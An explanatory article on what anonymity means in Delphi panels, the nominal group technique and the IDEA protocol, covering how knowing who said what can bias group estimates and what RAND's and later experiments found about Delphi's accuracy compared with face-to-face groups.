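# Anonymity in Delphi panels and structured expert elicitation

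## What is kept anonymous in Delphi, the nominal group technique and IDEA?

Expert elicitation is the practice of asking knowledgeable people for estimates when nobody has the data to settle a question. Organisations have used it to forecast the world's population and to estimate the number of starfish on a coral reef and, more recently, the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI. Structured elicitation sets rules about who answers when and how much each person sees of the others' answers, rather than having the experts simply meet and talk.

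In Delphi, the nominal group technique and the IDEA protocol, panelists give their final answers privately, and a facilitator (the person or team running the exercise) combines them by arithmetic. The privacy is partly meant to prevent deference. A junior panelist who sees that a famous colleague said 5 percent may move towards 5 percent without having learned anything. It is hard to judge whether hiding names prevents this, and whether estimates improve as a result, because the word "anonymous" covers so many arrangements.

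### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, devised Delphi in the late 1940s and early 1950s while working for the Air Force. In *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*, Dalkey and Helmer (1963) described its purpose as obtaining "the most reliable opinion consensus" of a group of experts.

Dalkey (1969), in *The Delphi Method*, wanted to reduce three problems with ordinary meetings, namely the influence of dominant individuals, irrelevant communication and group pressure to conform. He argued that the person who talks most tends to sway a group, although how much people talk has very little to do with how much they know, and that much of what sounds like problem-solving serves somebody's interests instead.

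Dalkey (1967), in *Delphi*, had already matched each of these problems with a remedy. Anonymity was meant to limit the influence of a dominant individual. Controlled feedback, in which panelists see only what the facilitator passes on, was meant to reduce irrelevant talk, or "noise". Taking a statistical summary as the group's answer, without requiring agreement, was meant to reduce the pressure to conform. An experiment that compares a whole Delphi panel with a meeting therefore tests all three remedies together rather than anonymity alone.

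In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) gives a worked example in which a panel, perhaps of demographers and sociologists, estimates how many people will be alive in the year 2000.

1. Each panelist writes down a number, alone, and rates their own competence on the question from 1 to 4. The facilitator works out the median and the interquartile range (the middle half of the answers).
2. Panelists see those figures, revise if they wish, and give their rationales, the written reasons for their estimates. Low estimates rested on birth control and rising prosperity, among other things, and high ones on medical advances and better farming.
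3. The facilitator returns the new median and range with a summary of the reasons on both sides. Panelists say which arguments fail to convince them, and why.
4. The counter-arguments go round in summary, and each panelist gives a final figure. The median of those figures is the group's answer.

Panelists never address each other directly. The facilitator condenses their rationales into a digest, which removes many of the stylistic clues to who wrote them. The facilitator also does not push for a single number, and Dalkey regarded a remaining spread of opinion as the normal outcome.

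Practice has varied since then. Khodyakov, Grant and colleagues (2023), in *RAND Methodological Guidance for Conducting and Critically Appraising Delphi Panels*, describe a classical form that often opens with an extra round in which panelists propose the issues. Published studies have two to seven rounds, mostly near the low end, because panelists drop out of long exercises and the remaining dissenters may give in just to finish. Laboratory versions tend to be simpler. Rowe and Wright, in *Expert Opinions in Forecasting*, point out that in many of them panelists give a single number and no written justification, so the feedback is an average without reasons.

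### The nominal group technique

The nominal group technique brings people together in a room or on a video call. It is called "nominal" because they start as a group in name only. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, list four stages. Panelists first write down ideas in silence, then present them one at a time in a round robin until nobody has a new one. The panel then clarifies the ideas, and finally everyone votes on them or ranks them. Logullo and colleagues recommend an odd number of panelists, nine at most, and a trained facilitator who makes sure everyone gets to speak.

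For numerical estimates, the sequence becomes estimate, talk, estimate. According to Rowe and Wright, panelists discuss the question openly but make their final judgments in isolation, and the facilitator averages the final estimates with equal weight. Rowe and Wright suggest that the discussion may be the only substantive difference from Delphi.

Members of a nominal group can work in silence without their ideas being private, though. Logullo and colleagues quote a description of a virtual nominal group that met to define a term used in health care. Its members had ten minutes to write definitions without consulting one another, but they wrote them in a shared online document. Each member then presented their own with the list on everyone's screen. They had up to a week to amend their contributions before each ranked all twelve definitions in a survey. The rankings were private, but by then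 everyone knew who had written each definition.

### The IDEA protocol

IDEA stands for "Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate". Hemming, Burgman and colleagues write in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol* that it arose from Australian government requests for help with biosecurity decisions, and that its developers later refined it in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The guide suggests 10 to 20 panelists.

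The panel starts with a joint meeting, usually a teleconference, at which the facilitator explains the process. Panelists then answer the questions privately. Until the discussion, they may consult anyone except each other. For a probability, they give the lowest plausible value, the highest and then a best guess. For a quantity, they also state how sure they are that the true value lies between their bounds.

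Panelists may have different levels of confidence in their intervals, such as 60 or 90 percent, so the facilitator adjusts all the intervals to a common level, typically 80 or 90 percent. The facilitator keeps the best guess fixed and scales the distance from it to each bound in proportion to the confidence level. For example, if a panelist is 60 percent confident in bounds of 4 and 22 around a best guess of 10, the facilitator multiplies each distance by 80/60 to reach 80 percent, which gives bounds of 2 and 26.

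Every panelist then receives a graph showing the group average and each individual estimate, labelled by codename. A facilitator leads a discussion by teleconference, email or web page, or in a workshop, to clear up different readings of the question and share evidence, not to reach consensus. Panelists then make a second estimate, again privately, and the facilitator usually takes the arithmetic mean of the lower bounds, best guesses and upper bounds separately.

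In one example from the guide, panelists estimated the density of crown-of-thorns starfish on part of the Great Barrier Reef. In the first round, all but one gave estimates of 0.50 or lower. The other panelist, codenamed LouLou, gave an estimate so high that the group mean was 10.16. After the discussion, three panelists, including LouLou, revised their estimates, and the mean fell to 0.32, much closer to the true figure of 0.14.

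Discussion can also reveal who is behind a codename. Facilitators following the guide pick out contrasting results and ask what could make the estimates so high or so low. If LouLou responds aloud by defending the one high number on the example's graph, the rest of the panel can probably work out who LouLou is.

### Five things a panel can hide

RAND's own early descriptions of anonymity did not quite coincide. In Dalkey (1968), in *Experiments in Group Prediction*, the requirement is that the facilitator passes on opinions without attributing them to individuals. Brown wanted anonymity for the arguments as well as the opinions. Neither formulation requires the membership of the panel to be secret, although Khodyakov and colleagues describe classical panelists as not knowing who the others are. Three kinds of anonymity among panelists are worth keeping apart:

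- Response anonymity: panelists see estimates or votes without learning who gave them.
- Argument anonymity: panelists see reasons and comments without learning who wrote them.
- Membership anonymity: panelists do not know who else is on the panel.

A panel can, to some extent, have any of these without the others. Colleagues who know who is taking part can still give their estimates anonymously. They may find it harder to keep their arguments anonymous, since specialists often recognise the points their colleagues habitually raise.

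Panelists may also be anonymous to the facilitator, or to the public that reads the results. Neither kind of anonymity directly affects deference between panelists, but both may affect how frank panelists are, for instance when the facilitator is also their employer or funder.

| Who or what is hidden | Classical Delphi | Nominal group technique | IDEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses, from other panelists | Yes | Final votes only; panelists present their first ideas in person | Yes, in both rounds, behind codenames |
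| Arguments, from other panelists | Yes | No | Not in a workshop or on a call; possible in a written discussion under codenames |
| Membership, from other panelists | Yes | No | Not after a joint opening meeting |
| Identity, from the facilitator | Usually not | Depends on how the facilitator collects the votes | No; the team goes back to individuals about apparent errors |
| Identity, from the public | Varies; reports often name the panelists but not their answers | Varies | Varies; individual estimates appear, and names only with permission |

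The Delphi column describes the classical form, but many Delphi panels depart from it. In the version most familiar in medicine, the RAND/UCLA Appropriateness Method, 9 to 18 experts rate treatments privately, meet in person to debate the ratings, and rate again. Its anonymity is closer to IDEA's than to that of the procedure Brown described. Khodyakov and colleagues also describe an online system, ExpertLens, whose discussion board identifies people by codes. The code may include the panelist's stakeholder group, such as clinician or patient, which can reveal some of the person's status even without a name. Some software is stricter and hides the answers even from the staff. Anonymity can also be temporary, since reports often list the panelists and some panelists become co-authors.

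Published studies use "anonymous" for nearly all of this. Logullo and colleagues explain ACCORD, a checklist of what a health study should report when it has used a consensus method. Under item M18, a study should report whether the design included anonymity, where and to whom it applied, and how the organisers guaranteed it. Three published passages illustrate the item. One comes from a three-day meeting where people sat together and voted on electronic keypads. Another comes from a Delphi panel whose administrator knew who had answered but kept the names from the co-chairs and the other panelists. In the third, an expert panel used the anonymous polling feature of a video call, which hid the votes from the organisers too. All three could truthfully report anonymous voting, but only the Delphi panel kept panelists from knowing who the others were.

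Two neighbouring items help readers reconstruct the rest. M14 covers whether people responded individually or in a group setting, and M17 covers whether the feedback was anonymised. ACCORD does not require panels to be anonymous, and Logullo and colleagues note that nobody is accountable for hidden votes. Authors need only report what they did. If a study omits this, readers cannot tell which kind of anonymity its results apply to.

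### What counts as accurate

Testing whether anonymity improves estimates requires a measure of accuracy. For a quantity whose true value is known, accuracy is the distance between the estimate and that value. RAND's researchers measured this distance on a logarithmic scale, as the absolute value of ln(x/T), where x is the group's median answer and T is the true value. Estimates of twice and half the true value therefore both have an error of 0.69. For the means in the starfish example, the error is 4.28 in the first round and 0.83 in the second.

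Probability estimates are usually judged by the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The estimate is compared with the outcome because there is no true probability to measure it against. A panelist who says 80 percent scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event occurs and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and an answer of 50 percent always scores 0.25. Because a single score is weak evidence of accuracy, panels are compared on their averages over many questions.

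Calibration, a separate property, is how closely panelists' stated confidence matches how often they turn out to be right. In the terms of IDEA's guide, if someone is 70 percent sure of each of ten similar intervals, the truth should fall inside seven of them. Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. Where it rains on 30 percent of days, a forecaster who says "30 percent" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella.

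The simplest baseline for all these measures is the statistical group, in which people never interact and their separate estimates are averaged. Its opposite is the interacting group, which discusses the question openly and gives a joint answer. If a Delphi panel is no more accurate than the statistical group, its rounds of feedback have not improved the estimate. Dalkey pointed out that the median is always at least as close to the truth as half of the individual answers, but it can still be far off when everyone is wrong in the same direction.

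Agreement is easy to mistake for accuracy because the facilitator can observe it on the day. Close agreement between independent estimates does give some reason for confidence. In Dalkey's 1968 experiments with students, average error in the first round was larger when the answers were more spread out. Agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy once panelists have seen each other's figures, because the feedback itself may have produced it.

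A small RAND experiment in 1964 put twenty almanac-style questions with known answers to two groups of staff members. One group received feedback between rounds, and the other simply answered again. Brown reports that the group with feedback reached a sharper consensus, but its second-round medians were no more accurate than the other group's. In Dalkey's account of what is evidently the same experiment, the people without feedback converged about as much on most questions, apparently just from thinking again. He named social pressure, rethinking and the transfer of information as causes of convergence, but could not yet say how much each contributed. With only 23 people in one group and 11 in the other, the experiment could hardly settle the effect of feedback.

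When no true answer is available, a facilitator can report only how far the experts' answers converged. In an experiment in the early 1950s, Dalkey and Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a set amount. The ratio of the highest answer to the lowest fell from about 100 to 1 in the first round to about 3 to 1 in the last, but the exercise could not show whether the answers had moved closer to the right number.

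## How can knowing who said what distort a group estimate?

Of the causes of convergence that Dalkey named, hiding names should affect social pressure and the transfer of information very differently.

### Approval and evidence

Deutsch and Gerard (1955), in *A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment*, distinguished two kinds of influence. Normative influence is pressure to meet other people's expectations, which in practice means changing an answer to gain approval or avoid disapproval. Informational influence is accepting what others say as evidence about reality. The two usually occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a panelist can endorse a figure she doesn't believe to keep the peace, or take a rival's figure seriously without wanting to please him.

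Deutsch and Gerard gave the example of someone who judges which of two lines in an optical illusion is longer, then learns that a trusted measuring instrument gives the opposite answer. That person may well change their mind, but not to win approval. A Delphi median can influence a panelist in the same way.

Anonymity should weaken normative influence but leave most informational influence in place. Colleagues cannot think less of a panelist for saying 2 percent if they don't know she said it. But if nine colleagues all say 20 percent, their agreement is still evidence without their names. In Deutsch and Gerard's experiment, people who faced a unanimous wrong majority and answered by pressing a button behind a partition still made more mistakes than people who judged alone.

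The difficulty of the question matters too. Deutsch and Gerard expected people who were unsure of their own answer to be more open to both kinds of influence, but to treat others' answers as weaker evidence if they doubted that the others knew any better. On a question that everyone finds equally hard, a panelist therefore has little reason to trust a colleague's figure over her own, but she may still be reluctant to stand alone with a number she cannot defend. If so, anonymity matters most on the kind of question that organisers convene expert panels to answer. Deutsch and Gerard had no data on the effect of doubting others' knowledge, so that part of the argument is conjecture.

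### Four routes from a name to a number

**Fear of disapproval** can distort an estimate even when no panelist is senior to the others. In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch had people state a judgment aloud after a group of their peers had all given the same wrong answer, and some repeated it. Response anonymity prevents this when panelists give only numbers. If they also give reasons, they need argument anonymity too, because a signed argument for a low figure reveals who gave that figure. Membership anonymity isn't needed for this purpose.

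None of the three helps a panelist who is worried about the facilitator. Panelists also have to believe that they are anonymous. Deutsch and Gerard learned from questionnaires that many of their participants behind partitions had not realised their answers were anonymous to the others.

**Deference to status** depends on whether panellists know whose estimate they are reading. Spears and Postmes (2013), in *Group Identity, Social Influence and Collective Action Online*, distinguish "anonymity to" other people, which makes a person less accountable to them, from "anonymity of" other people, which hides what sets them apart as individuals. Suppose an institute circulates its director's estimate under her name and then holds a secret ballot. The staff are anonymous to the director, so they can disagree safely, but they may still move towards her figure because they know it is hers.

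Bonner, Soderberg and colleagues (2022) had 360 people make estimates alone and then in face-to-face groups. The groups' answers leaned towards the estimates of members whom the others thought had relevant experience. People defer in this way partly because they can use a name to judge how far to trust a number. Response anonymity removes that information along with the pressure to defer. Panelists may still recognise an eminent colleague by her arguments, so argument anonymity matters too. Membership anonymity makes guessing harder, because panelists who don't know that a Nobel laureate is taking part won't look for the laureate's number.

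Status can also influence panelists when names are hidden. Bolger and Wright (2011), in *Improving the Delphi process*, warn that a panelist's confidence may signal status when it is not a valid cue to expertise. A facilitator who reports how sure each panelist is may therefore bring back some of the deference that the codenames were meant to prevent.

**Reluctance to retract** affects a panelist who has told a room that the answer is 30 percent and would lose face by writing 10. Deutsch and Gerard regarded this as another normative influence, a pressure to stand by one's own judgment that comes partly from other people and partly from oneself. They had some participants record a first answer before seeing what the others had supposedly said. Among participants behind partitions, the average number of errors copied from the false majority was:

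- 5.92 when they had written nothing down
- 3.90 when they had written on a pad that they then wiped clean
- 1.38 when they had written on a signed sheet that went to the experimenter

Commitment improved accuracy here because the experimenters had arranged for the majority to be wrong. On a real panel, the majority may be right, and commitment would then keep a mistaken panelist from correcting her first estimate.

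Response anonymity keeps panelists from publicly committing to a number, and argument anonymity does the same for those who have defended one. Membership anonymity protects a panelist's reputation outside the panel, but someone who argued for 30 percent under a codename last week still has a position to retract. None of the three removes a panelist's commitment to the facilitator, who is in the same position as the experimenter collecting the signed sheets. They also don't remove the commitment to oneself that the erasable pad was designed to isolate. Delphi and IDEA both start with a private written estimate, so they probably create a little of this self-commitment.

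Of the ways a group estimate can be distorted, anonymity does least to prevent **the weight given to whoever talks most**. *Testing the babble hypothesis* (2020) reports that speaking time predicts who emerges as a group's leader, even after allowing for intelligence, personality and gender. LSU's *Talk It Out, Babble On* (2025) describes a later experiment in which 198 students in 38 teams worked through a simulated climb of Everest over Zoom. Teammates were more likely to see those who spoke for longer as leaders. However, both studies measured perceived leadership rather than influence on an estimate.

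*Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* (2020) found that discussion was more likely to make a group more accurate when the most talkative member's initial estimate was on the same side of the group mean as the truth. One would expect this if talkative people pull the group towards their own view, whether or not it is accurate.

Response, argument and membership anonymity do not limit how much one person says. Argument anonymity hides the speaker's face and title, but in an online discussion without codenames, participants could mistake twelve comments from one person for the views of several. A better remedy is for the facilitator to condense the discussion so that each argument appears once. Dalkey relied on anonymity to limit dominant individuals, but his controlled feedback probably does more to limit those who dominate by talking.

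### What one leader costs

A simple model shows how much deference can matter. Suppose *n* panelists estimate a quantity, and their errors are independent, average zero and have variance s² (the average squared error of a single panelist). If the panelists don't influence one another, the mean of their estimates has variance s²/n, or 0.10s² for ten panelists.

Now let every panelist move a fraction *w* of the way towards one leader, who stays put. If M is the original mean and L is the leader's estimate, the new mean is

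(1 − w)M + wL.

M has variance s²/n and L has variance s². The covariance between them, which measures how far their errors move together, is s²/n, because the leader's own estimate makes up one nth of M. The variance of the new mean is therefore

(1 − w)²s²/n + w²s² + 2w(1 − w)s²/n.

The first and last terms add up to (1 − w²)s²/n, which leaves

s²[1/n + w²(1 − 1/n)].

If ten panelists each move halfway, the variance is s²(0.10 + 0.25 × 0.9), or 0.325s². This is more than three times what it would be if none of them moved, so the ten together are about as accurate as three panelists who never saw each other's answers.

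Recruiting more people does little to help, because the variance cannot fall below w²s² however large the panel is. If a thousand panelists each move halfway towards a leader, their group estimate is only about as precise as one from four independent panelists. *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds* (2020) cites a similar general result by Golub and Jackson, that a crowd stays accurate only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks towards zero as the crowd grows.

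Mild deference adds much less variance, because the increase depends on the square of *w*. If panelists move only a tenth of the way, the variance rises from 0.10s² to 0.109s². Assuming that they move halfway may well be too pessimistic for real panels. Bolger and Wright report that in studies of advice-taking, people usually give their own opinion too much weight and other people's too little.

If all the panelists move the same fraction towards the group mean instead of towards a leader, the mean does not change and only the spread shrinks, so the panel looks more certain without being more accurate. As Bolger and Wright argue, the estimate improves only if panelists who are further from the truth move more than those who are closer to it.

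So far the leader has been no better than anyone else. Suppose instead that the leader's error variance is ks², where *k* is less than 1. When the others move halfway, the leader's estimate has a weight of 0.55 in the new mean, and each of the other nine has a weight of 0.05. The two variances are then:

- with deference: s²(0.55²k + 9 × 0.05²) = s²(0.3025k + 0.0225)
- without deference: s²(0.01k + 0.09)

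Deference helps only if 0.2925k < 0.0675, so k, the ratio of the leader's error variance to a colleague's, must be below about 0.23. The standard deviation of the leader's error, which is the square root of the variance, must then be less than about 48 percent of a colleague's, so deferring to a leader who is only somewhat better than the rest makes the panel's estimate worse.

Deference to a leader helps when k < (2 − w)/(2 + (n − 1)w), where k is the leader's variance divided by that of each other panelist, n is the panel size including the leader, and w is the fraction of the way the others move toward the leader's estimate. In a panel of ten where the others move a tenth of the way, the leader's standard deviation need only be below about 81 percent of theirs. A little deference to a moderately better colleague is therefore useful, but the facilitator of an open meeting can't control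 how much panelists defer.

All of this assumes that the panelists' errors are unrelated, but they may share a bias, for example because everyone relied on the same flawed report. As Bolger, Rowe and colleagues (2023) note in *Virtuous opinion change in structured groups*, averaging cancels random errors but not a shared one. If every estimate is too high by an amount *b*, the group's expected squared error is b² plus the variance above, and deferring to a leader with the same bias leaves the b² unchanged. When *b* equals s, moving halfway toward the leader raises the total from 1.10s² to 1.325s², an increase of about 20 percent, compared with 225 percent without the bias. The larger the shared bias, the less deference matters and the less anonymity can achieve.

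If only the leader is unbiased, moving halfway toward the leader's estimate cuts the panel's average bias from 0.9b to 0.45b. This reduction outweighs the extra variance once *b* exceeds about 0.61s, even if the leader's random errors are as large as everyone else's. If the leader is the only biased member, the same movement raises the panel's bias from 0.1b to 0.55b.

### When hiding individuals strengthens the group

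The argument for anonymity assumes that people conform because someone might notice if they didn't. The social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) challenges that assumption. Its main developers were Stephen Reicher, Russell Spears, Martin Lea and Tom Postmes. *A Social Identity Model of Deindividuation Phenomena* (1995) is one of its founding statements.

The older theory of deindividuation held that people who are anonymous in a crowd lose their self-awareness and, with it, their inhibitions. The social identity model of deindividuation effects (SIDE) predicts instead that anonymity can make people follow a group's norms more closely, even when nobody is watching. People think of themselves sometimes as individuals and sometimes as members of a group. When they have the group in mind, hiding faces and personal details makes the differences between members less visible, so they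 see themselves and each other more in terms of the group. Spears and Postmes call this process depersonalization.

A group's norm can differ from its average opinion because, according to Spears and Postmes, the norm also reflects whatever distinguishes the group from its rivals. Members who conform to it can therefore end up with more extreme views than they started with, further from those of the other group.

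Deutsch and Gerard's experiment offers weak evidence of the same process. They told some of the participants behind partitions that they belonged to a group and that the most accurate groups would win theatre tickets. These participants copied an average of 12.47 errors, compared with 5.92 among those told nothing about a group, and seven of the fifteen spontaneously mentioned an obligation to the others. But no face-to-face group competed for the same prize, so the comparison shows only that belonging to a group can produce conformity despite anonymity. SIDE makes the stronger claim that anonymity can increase conformity.

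SIDE applies only when people have the group in mind. Spears and Postmes report that when an early experiment emphasised personal identity instead, anonymous participants moved away from the group's norm. The average effect is also modest. *The Effect of Anonymity on Conformity to Group Norms in Online Contexts* (Huang and Li, 2016) found a mean correlation of 0.16 between anonymity and conformity, with individual results from −0.41 to 0.76. Sassenberg notes in *The two faces of anonymity* that the usual experiments prevent participants both from seeing others and from being seen, so they cannot show which of the two matters. Much of the work that Spears and Postmes describe concerns attitudes and policy choices, where conformity cannot be scored as an error, so it is uncertain how far the findings apply to numerical estimates.

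### A panel split into camps

The two theories differ most clearly over a panel that is already divided. Suppose seven of ten panelists belong to a school of thought that puts the probability of an event at about 10 percent, and the other three belong to a rival school that puts it at about 30 percent. The group mean is about 16 percent.

On Deutsch and Gerard's account, attaching names to answers discourages panelists from breaking with their camp. A panelist who has come to doubt her side's figure risks her allies' disapproval if she changes her answer, and they are probably the people whose good opinion she values most. If answers are anonymous, she can change hers without anyone knowing. The camps' estimates should then move closer to the extent that the evidence persuades people, and some panelists may switch sides. If neither side finds the other's evidence convincing, the gap should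 remain, but because of that disagreement rather than loyalty.

SIDE predicts a different effect if panelists can still tell which camp each estimate or argument comes from, as they may when codes show affiliations or the arguments are familiar. Each camp then looks more uniform than it is, and panelists are expected to move towards their own camp's norm and away from the other's. If a camp of seven moved from 10 to 5 percent and a camp of three moved from 30 to 35 percent, the mean would fall from 16 to 14 percent because the larger camp counts for more. With five panelists in each camp, the same shifts would leave the mean at 20 percent, and the change would show only in the wider gap between the camps.

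If the facilitator also hides affiliations, and panelists think of themselves mainly as members of one panel, SIDE predicts that they will converge on the panel's own norm, which could easily be mistaken for persuasion. If they think of themselves mainly as individuals, anonymity should not increase conformity to either camp. Under SIDE, the organiser of a divided panel therefore has to decide whether to conceal the camps as well as the names, and which group, if any, to remind panelists of before they answer.

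## Are anonymous Delphi panels more accurate than face-to-face groups?

The oldest evidence comes from experiments comparing Delphi panels with groups that meet and talk. The Delphi panels have usually been more accurate, though often by a small margin. But these experiments test Delphi as a whole, so they cannot show how much of the margin is due to anonymity.

### RAND's experiments with students

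In the spring and summer of 1968, RAND ran a series of accuracy tests. Fourteen groups of 11 to 30 people, mostly UCLA students, gave about 13,000 answers to some 350 questions. They estimated, for example, how many telephones Africa had in 1965 and how many women were serving in the US Marines at the end of the Second World War. Dalkey chose almanac facts because he could check the answers, and because the students would not know them but would know enough to estimate them.

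Only two experiments compared Delphi with face-to-face discussion, and both were small. In one, ten graduate students working at RAND for the summer formed two groups of five. Each group discussed ten questions around a table and answered another ten by questionnaire from separate cubicles. The groups swapped question sets, so each question was answered by both methods. The questionnaires ran for four rounds, with the median and quartiles of the answers as feedback and, in some rounds, written reasons. The discussions had a randomly chosen leader and followed a set procedure in which the group listed what it knew, worked out several ways to reach an answer, judged which was soundest and tried to agree.

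The questionnaire group's median was closer to the truth on 13 of the 20 questions, and the discussion group's answer was closer on the other 7. If the two methods were equally good, the questionnaires would be closer on at least 13 of 20 questions about 13 percent of the time. Dalkey found no statistically significant difference in an analysis of variance, although a rank-based test favoured the questionnaires.

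The other experiment had 23 participants. They answered 20 questions alone, saw the median and quartiles for the whole group, and answered again. They then split into seven groups of three and one pair, discussed each question, and gave a third estimate, again individually. Dalkey had warned them about the usual problems with meetings and asked them to guard against these. The accuracy of the group medians changed as follows:

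| Change in the group median | More accurate | Same | Less accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| After feedback (round 1 to 2) | 8 | 8 | 4 |
| After discussion (round 2 to 3) | 9 | 3 | 8 |
| Overall (round 1 to 3) | 11 | 0 | 9 |

After the feedback, estimates had improved on four more questions than they had worsened on, but after the discussion the margin was only two. Dalkey inferred that the panel would have improved more without the discussion. That inference rests on a difference of two questions, and the discussion round itself produced almost as many improvements as deteriorations. The design also can't show how discussion affects people who haven't just been through a Delphi round. Because everyone gave their last estimate individually, the procedure was closer to a nominal group than to a meeting that has to agree on an answer.

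Dalkey concluded from these two experiments and an earlier one by Campbell that discussion makes group estimates worse more often than not, though he wanted further experiments to confirm it. *Group Judgment Technology*, an early-1970s research proposal for a project under Dalkey, makes a more modest claim, crediting anonymous feedback with only "a slight superiority" in the RAND comparison. It lists several changes that had produced much larger gains, including using bigger groups, providing extra factual information and selecting the panelists who rated themselves most competent. People also tend to underestimate uncertain numbers, and taking the 63rd percentile of the answers instead of the median reduced the logarithmic error by about 30 percent. An organiser could make any of these changes with or without anonymity.

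Under the proposal, discussion may also have done poorly for a reason unrelated to dominant personalities, which is that sharing information between members had little effect on accuracy. If five students know roughly the same few facts about telephones in Africa, they can learn little from one another.

### Campbell's forecasts and Sackman's objections

The most striking early result in Delphi's favour came from an experiment in Campbell's 1966 doctoral dissertation. Graduate students, some with business experience, made short-range forecasts of 16 economic indices. Some worked in Delphi panels for four rounds, and others in groups that could talk freely. According to Dalkey, the Delphi forecasts were more accurate for 13 indices and the other groups' for 2. If the methods were equally good and the indices unrelated, Delphi would do that well less than once in 200 attempts.

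Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, a critique published by RAND, objected that the indices were not independent. A group that is too optimistic about the economy will probably miss several indices in the same direction, so 13 wins may reflect only a few independent successes. The forecasts also covered such a short period that simply extrapolating past figures might have been as accurate as either kind of group, and Campbell had not checked this.

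Sackman's main complaint was about the groups that Delphi had beaten. They had no leader, and he thought an elected chairman might have changed the results substantially. He said they also had to follow a timetable modelled on the Delphi rounds, with a fixed period for each index whether or not they had finished. At each meeting, they had to state their individual estimates openly. But Dalkey says these groups could use whatever methods they liked. If Sackman is right, they lacked both the freedom of an ordinary meeting and the privacy of a Delphi panel.

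At the end of the study, Campbell brought all the teams together face to face to agree on forecasts for four or five of the indices. Discussion made seven of nine forecasts worse in the teams that had used Delphi, but improved six of nine in the teams that had not. Dalkey counted this as further evidence against discussion. Another explanation is that any change was more likely to worsen accurate forecasts and improve poor ones.

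Sackman made a similar objection to the RAND experiment with ten students. He noted that the difference was not statistically significant, but did not mention the rank test. He also argued that choosing leaders at random "effectively stacks the odds" against a successful discussion. An earlier review by Maier emphasised how much groups depend on an experienced leader who acts as a neutral facilitator. Delphi always has a facilitator, so a fair comparison would give the meeting a competent chair as well.

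Sackman had no data showing that better leadership would have closed the gap, but some came later. According to Rowe and Wright, Miner found in 1979 that groups whose leaders had been taught to direct a discussion were significantly more effective than Delphi groups. However, Miner measured effectiveness by multiplying the quality of a group's answer by how acceptable its members found it, so the result does not reflect accuracy alone.

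Sackman cited contrary evidence from a 1970 experiment by Farquhar, who asked groups to make estimates for a complex piece of software. The face-to-face group consistently did substantially better than the Delphi group. Sackman describes the experiment in one sentence, without group sizes or error figures, so it is weak evidence on its own. But the result is plausible, because people estimating the work in a software project may first need to agree on what the program has to do, and that is probably easier by talking than by exchanging medians.

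Software engineers brought discussion back into the method. *Delphi and group estimation* (2021), an overview from the programmers' association ACCU, describes Farquhar as the first to use Delphi for software estimation. It credits Barry Boehm with Wideband Delphi, in which the experts meet instead of remaining anonymous. Boehm had also prompted Sackman's critique, because he was convinced that a RAND evaluation of Delphi was long overdue.

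Sackman rejected both the general claim that Delphi is more accurate than discussion and the opposite claim. Either method might be more accurate, depending on the task and how people carried it out. *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence* gives one reason why results might vary. Exchanging only numbers has a relatively stable effect on accuracy, but the effect of discussion depends on how the estimates were distributed before anyone spoke. Two competent experiments could therefore reach opposite conclusions because their participants began with different patterns of error.

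### Counting wins

In *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, Rowe and Wright (1999) reviewed experiments comparing the accuracy of Delphi with that of other methods. Delphi was more accurate than interacting groups in five studies, less accurate in one, and tied in two. It was more accurate than statistical groups in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two.

In their later chapter, Rowe and Wright name the studies behind each score. The five studies that favoured Delphi over meetings were by Van de Ven and Delbecq, Riggs, Larreché and Moinpour, Erffmeyer and Lane, and Sniezek. Gustafson and colleagues found a small advantage for meetings. Fischer found no clear difference, and neither did Sniezek in a second study. The score leaves out an experiment by Brockhoff, in which Delphi seemed more accurate on almanac questions but less accurate on forecasts.

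Five wins to one is weaker evidence than it sounds. If a coin toss had decided each of the six studies that had a winner, Delphi would have won five or more about 11 percent of the time. Graefe and Armstrong (2010), in *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, excluded two of the papers because they did not measure accuracy on a quantitative task. That left three wins to one, and Delphi would do at least that well by chance 31 percent of the time.

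The coin test makes the score of twelve to two look much more convincing, because luck alone would produce a result that good less than once in 100 attempts. But Rowe and Wright counted several kinds of result as wins for Delphi:

- Five studies reported significant gains in accuracy over the rounds, although two of them may have analysed the same data.
- Another five found Delphi better more often than not, or by a margin that was not statistically significant.
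- Two found an advantage only under some conditions. Panels in a study by Parenté and colleagues became better at predicting when an event would happen, but not whether it would. Jolson and Rossow's panels became more accurate only on questions within their own field.

If a Delphi panel is more accurate than a statistical group, that is also not evidence for anonymity, because the members of a statistical group never see one another's answers and so have nobody to defer to. Delphi adds feedback and a second chance to answer. The second chance may explain much of the improvement, since many of the studies compared a panel's last round with its own first. Boje and Murnighan, and separately Parenté and colleagues, compared Delphi panels with people who answered again without feedback. Rowe and Wright took the results to suggest that the feedback was superfluous or even harmful.

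They suspected that the lack of reasons in the feedback was at fault. In their 1996 experiment, accuracy improved most among panelists who saw other people's reasons without averages. Those who saw averages, or nothing at all, changed their forecasts more but not towards the truth. All of these procedures kept panelists anonymous, so anonymity cannot explain the differences in accuracy.

A count of wins also doesn't show the size of the effect, because it gives the same weight to a study in which Delphi halved the error and one in which the difference was barely detectable. Rowe and Wright concede that the gains are not always large, and that the time and expense of a Delphi panel may outweigh them.

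It is hard to say which way the choice of participants biases the results. Most of the experimenters asked students about subjects they knew little about. As Rowe and Wright point out, someone guessing the diameter of Jupiter has good reason to move towards the group average, but that average consists of other people's guesses. Experts might benefit more from Delphi because they have real information to share. They might also benefit more from a meeting, because they know, or think they know, their colleagues' strengths and weaknesses and can decide whose opinion to accept.

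Almanac questions may also be a poor substitute for forecasts. Based on some RAND experiments with predictions, Dalkey thought groups behaved much the same on both, but he wanted more controlled tests. Graefe and Armstrong cite work by Wright and Ayton suggesting that findings about calibration on general-knowledge questions don't apply to forecasting. Brockhoff's mixed result is another reason for caution.

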